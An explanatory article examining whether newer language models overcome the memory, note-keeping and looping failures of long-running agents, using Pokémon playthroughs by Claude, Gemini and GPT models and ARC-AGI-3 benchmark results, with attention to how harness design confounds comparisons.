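# Do stronger models fix the failures of long-running AI agents that depend on notes?

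## What is a notes-based agent, and what goes wrong with it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might run commands, edit files, search the web or press the buttons of a game. Some of these tasks last for hours or weeks. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay frozen throughout, so what the agent discovers is kept only as text. Recent text sits in the model's input, but older text survives only if the agent or the software around it has put it into a note or a summary. A notes-based agent is an agent with frozen weights that relies on such notes and summaries to carry knowledge forward.

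These agents have a reputation for repeating mistakes, going in circles and losing sight of their goals. People often ask whether a better "base model" would cure this. They mean the underlying model, that is, the language model itself apart from the software around it. (Researchers also use "base model" for a model that has gone through pretraining and nothing further, which is a different thing.)

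### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, tools, memory and prompts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex, and most harnesses follow the same pattern. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. In a game, the tool call is a button press and the result is the next screen. If the agent keeps notes, either the harness puts them into the prompt or the agent opens them with a tool.

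The model keeps nothing between calls. If a fact from the run is missing from the prompt at step 500, the model cannot use it, even if it wrote that fact out clearly at step 40.

Each pass makes the prompt longer, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, which is the text a model can read at one moment, measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments). Bolin points out that the window also has to hold the model's output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Well before then, the agent can suffer from what Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot", in which a model becomes less accurate as its input grows, even when the input contains all the facts it needs. The harness eventually has to cut the history, and harnesses differ considerably in how they do it.

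### Ways of cutting the history

The crudest method is rolling truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages when the window is full. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games, does this once the conversation passes 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The agent then loses whatever it learned in its opening moves, unless a later message repeats it.

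Compaction replaces the long history with a summary so that the run can continue. Codex does this automatically when the token count crosses a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can lose a detail whose importance only shows later. Losses can also accumulate over repeated summaries. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, describes a Pokémon-playing agent whose harness summarises the history every 100 turns and compresses the summaries again every 1,000, so an observation from turn 50 has been summarised twice by turn 1,000. A more drastic variant, which Anthropic has used for long coding jobs, clears the whole context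 window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file.

Retained reasoning is a separate setting. Current models write private reasoning before they act, and a harness can keep that reasoning available on later steps or discard it. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded it after every action. The model could still read its past moves and some brief comments on them, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

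Notes proper are text or files that the agent writes during a run and reads again later. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) gives a small, fully published example. On each turn, Hu's harness gives the model one screenshot and the model's own notes, and the model can only press buttons or overwrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaces the history, including the old screenshots. The model always sees its notes because the harness pastes them into every prompt. Other harnesses give the agent a folder of files, and the agent has to decide to open one.

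### One fact on its way through a run

Suppose an agent is exploring a castle in a game. At step 40 it tries to open an iron door, and the game displays a message that the door is locked and the cook has the key. The agent doesn't meet the cook until step 900, long after the harness has cut step 40 from the history. To ask for the key, the agent must still have this information, which can be lost in five places.

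The model may misread the screen or dismiss the message without taking it in. No memory system can recover a fact the model *never noticed*.

The model may also read the message correctly, try another corridor, and make no note, so the fact is *not written down*. The harm appears only after step 40 is cut from the window. The omission is understandable, because at step 40 the castle may contain a dozen locked doors and the agent can't tell which one will matter.

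The fact can also be *written down wrongly*. The note "The iron door does not open" is close to what happened but ruins the run. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that isolate the failures of memory software, includes a task built around this kind of loss. In one item, a character draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that stores only "draws elaborate maps" loses the condition and will give wrong answers from then on. A bad note can be worse than none. In one of Hu's earlier runs, a small model noted that all movement directions failed and kept acting on that note for more than 1,800 turns, even though the screen showed otherwise, until Hu abandoned the run.

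In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item the agent had followed. The most common single cause, at 20% of all the failures, was a memory item that was wrong. Lee and colleagues think this happens because a past run is labelled only as a success or a failure, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which of the run's many actions made the difference.

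Even when a note is correct, the agent may never open the file that contains it, or a search of the notes may return something else. In either case, the fact was *not looked up*. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested nine combinations of storage and search with questions about long conversations. Retrieval failures affected between 11% and 46% of all questions, depending on the combination. These figures include cases where the stored text lacked the needed detail, so some of the failures occurred at earlier stages.

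In the last failure, *looked up but ignored*, the correct note is in the prompt but the agent still walks past the cook. Yuan and colleagues found this in only 4–8% of questions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found nearly the opposite when they tampered with material that agents had saved from earlier tasks. Scrambling the raw records of past runs hurt performance badly on most tasks, but corrupting the condensed lessons, or even replacing them with meaningless symbols, often changed almost nothing. The two results probably concern different kinds of note. A stored fact about a conversation answers a question directly, whereas an agent has to turn a general lesson into an action, and Zhao and colleagues judged many of the lessons too vague to guide one. A note about a cook and a key is much closer to a stored fact.

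The five failures can look identical from outside, because in each one the agent may return to the iron door and push it again. In a loop, the agent repeats an action or plan that has already failed. In a lost goal, the agent forgets the assignment itself and stops pursuing it without having decided to drop it.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible rule for telling the causes apart, which is to blame the earliest faulty step whose correction would have prevented the failure. If an agent passes the cook at step 900 because its note describes the door as impossible to open, its mistake was in writing the note. The rule is hard to automate. On 160 failures that people had already diagnosed, the paper's tracing program, running on GPT-5.4, identified the right type of error 54% of the time. Percentages that rest on a model's judgement, including the 52% from Lee and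 colleagues, are best treated as rough.

### Two explanations

On the capability view, these failures come from weak perception, weak reasoning and poor note-keeping, and they shrink with each generation of models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports a result that fits this view. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room for compaction it had. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. The later models may also have been better at searching, so better summaries may not explain the whole gain.

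According to the structural view, agents that rely on frozen weights and notes will keep some failures even with better models, because a note holds only what its writer thought to put into words, and reading it is not the same as having learned. Zhao and colleagues compared six models of one family, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models did better overall, but tampering with the condensed lessons affected them just as little as the smaller ones, even though each model had written its own lessons. Garg and colleagues tried stronger models in existing memory systems and saw little improvement, and in several cases a decline. Their result supports the structural view less than it first appears to, because the limit may come from the particular memory software rather than from frozen weights, and different software might remove it.

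The two views make different predictions in two kinds of experiment. The first puts newer models into an unchanged harness. The capability view predicts that all five failures will keep becoming less common, even in runs much longer than the context window. The structural view also predicts a fall at first, since a better model will misread fewer screens and garble fewer notes. But it predicts that the failure rate will then level off above zero, that most of the remaining failures will involve things the agent could not have known to write down, and that longer runs will bring more of these failures back. An initial improvement is therefore consistent with both views, so the experiment has to show whether the improvement stops.

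The other experiment runs one model in two harnesses. If the model's own weakness causes its failures, it should fail in the same way in both, provided both give it the same information. If the cause is the loss of information when experience is reduced to notes, the harness that preserves more of the original history should do better, though both should still fail once a run is long enough. A failure could also come from the test setup rather than from the model or its frozen weights. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and got 13.3% with the official harness. It got 38.3% with retained reasoning, and with compaction instead of rolling truncation. OpenAI has an interest in both the score and the settings, which are features of its own product. But the weights were frozen in both runs, so frozen weights don't make the 25-point shortfall unavoidable.

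Harness effects are not always this large. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding harnesses. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning one harness. One of the three cannot cut its history and stops when the window is full, yet it did about as well as the others. Most of those tasks must have fitted inside a single window, where the choice between truncation and compaction rarely arises.

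### Why generations are hard to compare

Developers usually rebuild the harness as models change, though *Gemini 2.5* compares different Gemini models in the same Pokémon harness. Anthropic added full context resets for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and removed them when Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing so. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, and that earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Fable 5 had the thinner harness, so the comparison if anything understates the progress, by an unknown amount.

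Changing the harness can affect a model's score as much as moving to a new model generation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on *SWE-bench Pro*, a test of software repair, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the agreement between harnesses about which models are better at 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, and recommends testing the same models in several harnesses.

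Long runs are also expensive, so there are few of them. Hu paid $65.40 for a single run of 1,785 turns, which won the first of the game's eight badges, and guessed that a complete game would cost a four-figure sum. On ordinary coding tasks, which are cheap to repeat, Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the results of ten runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6 percentage points. A single playthrough by each of two models doesn't show how much each model's results vary.

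Famous games bring a different problem, because the models have read about them. Hu told Fable 5 in the prompt not to rely on what it knew of Pokémon, but it wrote "Oak's Parcel", an item it would have to fetch, into its notes 141 turns before receiving it. In Pokémon Crystal, which Hu thinks the model knows in less detail, the same model in the same harness failed to get past one early route in 763 turns, including restarts. With one session of each game, this is only suggestive. But a model does not need to notice, write down or look up a fact it already has from training, so it can make progress in a famous game even with blank notes.

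## How have successive models fared in long Pokémon runs?

In Pokémon Red, the player travels around a region called Kanto to win badges from eight gyms, then goes through a cave called Victory Road to a final series of battles. Pokémon Blue is almost the same game. A person needs roughly 25 hours to finish, and an agent needs thousands of steps.

Since early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic has run a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon, in which successive Claude models attempt Pokémon Red. The harness gives the model a screenshot, some text from the game's memory, a navigation tool and note files that the model manages itself. The stream counts steps. A step is one pass through the agent loop and can include several button presses.

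| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Where it lost most time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Second town | 14,000 | Second town |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Three badges | Over 200,000 | Mt. Moon, Cerulean City |
| Opus 4 | Three badges | – | Erika's gym, Team Rocket Hideout |
| Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, Victory Road | About 230,000 | Cinnabar Mansion (112,000), Silph Co. (50,000) |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there | Victory Road (months) |
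| Opus 4.7 | Finished, May 2026 | Not comparable | Travel between unfinished dungeons |
| Fable 5 | Finished FireRed, June 2026 | None published | – |

The Sonnet 3.5 row comes from Anthropic's own account of its tests, which Hu relays. In the same account, Opus 4.6 had three badges after 14,000 steps. Fable 5 played FireRed, a remake of Red with the same region and more detailed graphics.

### Stuck at three badges

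In Anthropic's testing, Sonnet 3.7 needed about 35,000 steps to win three badges, and on the public stream it still had only three after more than 200,000 steps. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a run in which the game returned the player to a Pokémon Center near Mt. Moon, a cave early in the game, and the model concluded that it had crossed the cave. A more promising run ended in a loop because the model never realised it had to talk to a character named Bill. Claude also spent dozens of hours looking for the way out of Cerulean City, found it, and then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city, according to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*.

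Poor vision explains much of this. *Research Notes*, a 2025 account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, calls the models' vision of the game "Really Bad". None of them could reliably tell doors, trees, people and obstacles apart. Sonnet 3.7 also wrote plenty of notes but seldom read them, so some of what it forgot was still in its files. The mistake at Mt. Moon was different because the model drew a wrong conclusion about where it was, and any note based on that conclusion would also have been wrong.

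Opus 4 was widely publicized for its stamina when it came out in May 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025) repeated the claim that it had played the game on its own for 24 hours, and Anthropic also said that the model kept much better memory files than its predecessors. But it won the same three badges in Red and then got stuck. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the sticking point sooner but got no further in the story.

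To progress, the model had to get through Erika's gym, which stands behind a small tree that the player has to cut down, and the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze of floor arrows that slide the player along. If Anthropic was right about the memory files, better note-keeping alone led to no progress here, probably because the model never saw what it needed to write down.

### The Card Key and the mansion

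Opus 4.5 had far better vision than earlier models and recognised gyms and shops when they appeared. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps and could usually repeat anything it had written instructions for. But at Erika's gym it spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, walking around the building and trying to cut through the roof.

While looking for an open path, the model walked past the tree even though it was on the screen. Minutes later, after giving up on finding a path, it would sometimes notice the tree on the way back. It eventually left for the Team Rocket Hideout, where it lost about 9,000 steps to a similar oversight. The only way forward was over two arrows on its left, but it was trying to reach a goal on the right. It stood on that spot dozens of times and noticed the arrows fewer than five times. When it returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the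 tree almost at once. An inability to see the objects can't explain either stall, because the same model could see them when it was looking for something else.

Opus 4.5 took about 50,000 steps to get through Silph Co., an office building with many floors, after taking 29,000 for the whole run up to that point. To get through, the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. The harness printed a small text label on the screen wherever there was a person or an item, but Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and mostly failed to register them. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks before picking up the key on a pass no different from the others.

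Forgetting made this worse, because the model lost track of which floors it had covered. But even a perfect record would have listed the right floor as searched and empty. The earliest mistake was in the model's reasoning. It had a fixed idea that floor items don't matter, and this then impaired its perception.

Notes helped Opus 4.5 in the next area, the Safari Zone. It got through in about 8,000 steps by searching methodically and recording where it had been, though viewers had expected a disaster. It left behind an item that it needed for Strength, a move that pushes boulders. Much later it worked out what it had missed, and its old notes led it back to the place quickly, because a route is easy to put into words.

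The Cinnabar Mansion was much harder to put into words, and it took 112,000 steps over several months. Its switches open some barriers and close others. To learn the pattern, an agent has to compare the barriers before and after each press, often on screens that it can't see at the same time, so it depends on its own record of what changed. Opus 4.5 kept drawing wrong conclusions about what each switch did and writing them down. Bad notes did more damage here than in any of the other long stalls, although they were the result of bad reasoning.

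Opus 4.6 then got from the start of the game to Victory Road, including the mansion, in about 30,000 steps, so it spent at most about a quarter as long in the mansion as Opus 4.5 did. Small changes in the harness may have helped, but the model's weights were still frozen and it still had to rely on written notes to retain what it learned. A better model was therefore enough to fix most of what went wrong in the mansion.

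### The switches of Victory Road

In the Victory Road cave, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, which look like round marks on tiles. Opus 4.5 could not find the switches and was still trying at about 230,000 steps, when Hershey reset the stream for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 got stuck in the same cave for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach, but this method became hopeless in the larger rooms.

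People who watched the stream disagree about why the model stalled. Some think it couldn't see the switch. Others recall that Opus 4.6 often described the tile as unusual, wondered whether it was an item, and decided it was floor decoration. Occasionally it guessed correctly that the tile might be a switch, but then a ladder or some other feature distracted it. This second account is more specific, and it also explains why the model sometimes put a boulder on the switch deliberately. If it is right, the stall was mainly a failure of reasoning, because when a puzzle calls for a special tile and one tile in the room looks different, the model should try that tile first.

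One viewer also remembers that Opus 4.6 wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped it with the switch puzzles that followed. The model later deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

This loss doesn't fit any of the five places where the fact about the iron door could disappear. The model had noticed the fact, recorded it correctly, looked it up and used it, but then misjudged which notes it would still need. A child who had worked out one switch would recognize the next one without needing a note. If the recollection is accurate, this loss is the best evidence in the Claude runs for the structural view, because the failure came from having to keep knowledge in a file, though a more careful model might have kept the note.

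Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it two new tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for saving screenshots for reference. It didn't need the zoom tool for the Victory Road problem, because it could see the switches without it. The saved screenshots helped in small ways. In Cerulean City, for instance, the model had walked past the Pokémon Center because it thought it was a shop, and a saved screenshot later helped it correct the mistake.

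The model found the boulder puzzles hard even though it could see them. In one room, both its notes and the screenshots showed a switch to the left, but the model took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It did write down its solutions well enough to solve the same puzzles again several times. After losing a close final battle, it bought healing items and revives before the next attempt, and remembered to use them.

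Opus 4.7 also had some luck. Earlier Claude models tended to use Dig, a move that lets the player escape from a cave, whenever a puzzle confused them, and escaping resets the boulders. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, it had no Pokémon that could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make space.

### Leaving loops sooner

The clearest change in habits is that later models leave loops sooner. Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessors at noticing that it had tried something before, as long as the earlier attempt was still in the context window. Viewers thought Opus 4.7, and probably Opus 4.6, were better still, though nobody has measured this. One close observer found 4.7 slightly more stubborn than 4.6. Opus 4.7 also learned to walk around opposing trainers, which earlier models had treated as random encounters.

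The same readiness to try something else also slowed Opus 4.7 down. When it had trouble in the dark Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch a move that lights up caves. It would have done better to carry on, because the harness already marked the walkable tiles and it didn't need the light as a human player would. It also went back and forth between several dungeons that it could have solved one at a time, leaving each when it became difficult and losing time on the journey.

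Leaving a puzzle unsolved is not always a mistake, since it got Opus 4.5 unstuck at Erika's gym. A break helps when the agent is stuck on a wrong assumption, because it may drop the assumption by the time it returns. If the puzzle only needs more work, leaving wastes the trip and perhaps the progress. The agent can't easily tell which situation it is in. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, couldn't find a use for the Card Key, gave up, and solved the puzzle on a later visit.

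The models rarely lose their goals in these runs, however. Opus 4.5 was still looking for the mansion's key after months of failure, when viewers had given up on the run. The models know the plot of Red from training, which must make the goal hard to lose.

### Gemini and GPT

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game before Claude did. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, runs a stream similar to Claude's for Google's models, and Gemini completed Pokémon Blue there in May 2025, after about 106,500 steps and more than 800 hours. A second run with a later version of the model took 36,801 steps and 406 hours.

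Zhang's harness gave its model far more help than Hershey's did. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* notes that Gemini had fuller text labels and a text map of explored areas. It also had specialist helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's information page, explains that Zhang was still developing the harness during the first run and occasionally stepped in to improve the agent's general reasoning. He gave it one specific hint, about talking to a character twice, and did not intervene in the second run. The drop in steps between the two runs therefore reflects a better harness as well as a newer model.

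Even with this help, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated work it had already done. In the second run it needed seven attempts at the final battles, and after failures it spent many hours solving Victory Road again when it could have flown straight to the end. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* describes a pattern that Google called "Agent Panic" in its own report, in which the agent tried to escape and played worse when its team was weak. The Claude models' use of Dig looks similar. When Zhang left the stream running after the first victory, Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, which it had crossed before. The map had no unexplored areas left to guide it.

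From the second game onward, Zhang and his co-authors replaced the hand-written specialists with general tools for writing code, editing notes and defining helpers, and left Gemini to build what it needed (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Harness*). With these tools, it finished Yellow Legacy, a modified version of the game, on hard mode in August 2025 and Crystal, an official sequel, that November. By early 2026, a Gemini model had finished Blue without the map, the ready-made specialists or the precomputed list of walkable tiles. It could still write its own path-finding programs, which Claude could not do on Hershey's stream, but otherwise the two harnesses had become comparable.

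Zhang also ran the fairest comparison between generations. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, both models played the same game with the same harness. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges. This was a single race, but the gap is very wide, and a difference in harness can't explain it.

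OpenAI's models have needed far fewer steps than Claude. According to *Livestream*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, o3 won the first badge in 710 steps, while Claude 3.7 took 5,000. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 finished the game in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, roughly three times as long as a human player takes. At that point, Claude Opus 4.5 had taken almost 49,000 steps and was still looking for the Card Key.

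Much of that difference came from a map that filled in as the agent explored, and from prompts to explore everything first. An agent with such a map doesn't need to remember which floors it has searched, and it tends to visit the corner where the key is. Some of what looks like forgetting in the Claude runs therefore comes from the harness, and ordinary software can fix it without changing the model's weights.

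### Vision-only runs

Two models have since beaten FireRed with hardly any help. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had done so using only screenshots, and the next month OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten the game in a vision-only harness, on the stream GPT_Plays_Pokemon.

These are large advances over what models could do a year or so earlier. Hu cites VideoGameBench, a test in which models play from raw screenshots in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of its games and less than 1% of Crystal. In Hu's own harness, where the game also keeps running while the model thinks, Fable 5 discovered on the first route that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It wrote a note of this, which remained through dozens of compressions of the history, and it never struggled with a ledge again in the 2,000-turn session.

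It is hard to tell from the complete runs how often the old failures still happen. Anthropic has published no step count, cost or number of attempts, and its time-lapse video lasts less than a minute. Fable 5 might have got through Victory Road quickly or spent a week there. Hu estimated from the pace of the first badge that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns, long enough for a model to get stuck in loops many times.

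### How far the runs can be compared

Nearly every result in the Claude sequence comes from a single run. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the same harness on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it every time, but its fastest run took under six and a half hours and its slowest nearly 21. Since one model's time can vary threefold over the first gym, a modest difference between two single playthroughs is weak evidence that one model is better. Luck is a less likely explanation for the fall from 112,000 steps in the mansion to fewer than 30,000, or for five Claude models in a row stopping at three badges.

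*The PokeAgent Challenge* was a response to the difficulty of comparing these runs. It concludes that nobody can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing in 173 hours was a better performance than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, because the games, harnesses and measures all differ. It proposes describing every system by what the model is shown of the game, which tools and memory it has, what feedback it gets and whether it has been fine-tuned for the task. In its tests, leading models without a harness completed effectively none of the opening of Emerald. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got caught in dialogue. Coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex did not fix this. Agents using them made false assumptions about their progress, although the same models succeeded in the paper's own harness.

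The harness for Opus 4.7 gave the model more help in some ways and less in others. Besides the two visual tools, Hershey allowed longer sequences of button presses in a single step, including repeated presses in menus and conversations. Over time, he had also removed a second Claude that criticised the first one's decisions, along with visual hints and general advice in the prompt. No one has run the older models in the new harness, so the net effect is unknown.

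The longer sequences also make step counts less comparable, because a model that presses more buttons per step will appear to need fewer steps whether or not it plays better. One observer suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to cover the same part of the game. The number of presses per step varies between models even under the same rules. In Hu's harness, where models are invited to make one to five presses per turn, Fable 5 averaged 3.3, while Opus 4.8 never went above three in earlier informal runs. Comparisons with GPT-5's 6,470 steps are even weaker, because those steps were counted in a different harness.

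Later models' improvement in the early game may partly come from better recall of walkthroughs. Gemini's first run got past Cerulean City, where Claude had been stuck, because the model recalled from training that a tree on the east side blocks the exit. Later Claude models could recall this too, along with roughly where to find the important moves and dungeon exits. The models show little sign of having memorised the solutions to individual puzzles, though, so the stalls in the mansion and Victory Road are better evidence about reasoning and notes than the number of badges is. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu has since tried Fable 5 on a fan-made game that its training data was unlikely to cover.

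*Continual Harness* avoids several of these problems. It measures progress in button presses, repeats each condition at least three times and holds the harness fixed while the model changes. In the most basic version, the model sees the screen and a text map of the visible area and can press buttons, but has no stored notes. Over 24-hour runs of Emerald, the Pro model of Google's Gemini 3 family reached a median of 98% of the 31 milestones, the smaller Flash 77% and the smallest, Flash-Lite, 20%. The models differ in size rather than generation, but the result matches the capability view's prediction.

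Each model could then rewrite its own prompt, notes, tools and helpers as it played. Pro reached all the milestones, and its median cost fell from $215 to $130. Flash gained little, and its results became erratic. Flash-Lite got worse, reaching between 3% and 13% of them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the notes because other things changed too, but it suggests that a model has to be fairly strong to benefit from its own records at all.

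As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete run of an official Pokémon game by a language model released since August. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week, but Jev is not a language model. It chooses from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. GPT-6 Astra has finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

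Recent models can be compared on a common measure, though only over the start of the game. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames of game time a model takes to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so the results don't depend on how a step is defined. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes at the Game Boy's speed. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, well before the first gym. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Counting only badges would score the three successful models equally, although Grok 4.6 took about three times as long as Opus 5.

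## Can a frozen model learn an unfamiliar game within one run?

A model trained on walkthroughs of a game can seem to learn the game quickly when it is only remembering them. In a game that was not in its training data, it has to discover the rules by playing and keep them in its context window or its notes. By late 2026, the best models could do this in small puzzle games, often in fewer moves than people need. There is less evidence from larger games, and it is less encouraging.

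### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched on 25 March 2026. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that there are no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

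The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things can fall or bounce. The designers also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

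Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes clear by luck. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who clears the tutorial without understanding it is likely to get stuck soon afterwards. The games therefore test whether a player can carry knowledge forward as well as solve puzzles.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 hidden games and reserves another 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished on first sight. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

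The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, not only on whether it finishes. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides this by the agent's number, and squares the result. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions:

- An agent that also needs 20 gets 100% for the level.
- An agent that needs 40 gets (20/40)², or 25%, an example that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also uses.
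- An agent that needs 200 would get (20/200)², or 1%.

In official tests, the harness would stop this last agent at 100 actions, because the limit is five times the human number. Only moves in the game count toward the limit, so the model can think for any length of time between them.

Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that plays the first two levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck earns 3/15, or 20%. A score below 1% means that a model achieved almost nothing. For example, an agent could get 0.43% by clearing only the tutorial level, as efficiently as a person, in three or four of the 55 hidden games.

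### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the text it writes in its replies, which makes it a very simple notes-based agent. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
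| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 1 May | Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| 1 June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 directly above the summer's scores, without naming a harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the foundation's 4 December announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Fable's 97.7% must therefore be an adapter score too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out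 that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's score in the same harness as Sol's is 62.7%.

The Standard column is not perfectly uniform either. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how, on 14 April, the foundation republished 15 of the games and made the scoring more lenient by changing the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. This change may explain some of the difference between the 0.26% given for frontier AI in the launch announcement and the 0.50% in the table.

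A June change to the system prompt matters more for notes. The original prompt said that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but it did not suggest using the reply to keep track of anything. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only an action and no reasoning, which left them without notes. The new prompt explicitly invites the model to carry context forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the expected $40,000 cost, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% may understate what it could have done with notes.

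The prompt can't explain the main rise, because most of it came later. Claude went from 1.5% to 30.2% between 1 June and 24 July, and OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The comparisons are inexact because each score comes from one run, and the foundation tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Astra's best run in the Standard harness also cost $26,098, despite the foundation's policy of capping spending at $10,000 per run, so it may have been able to reason for longer than earlier models. These differences are small compared with a rise from under 1% to over 60%.

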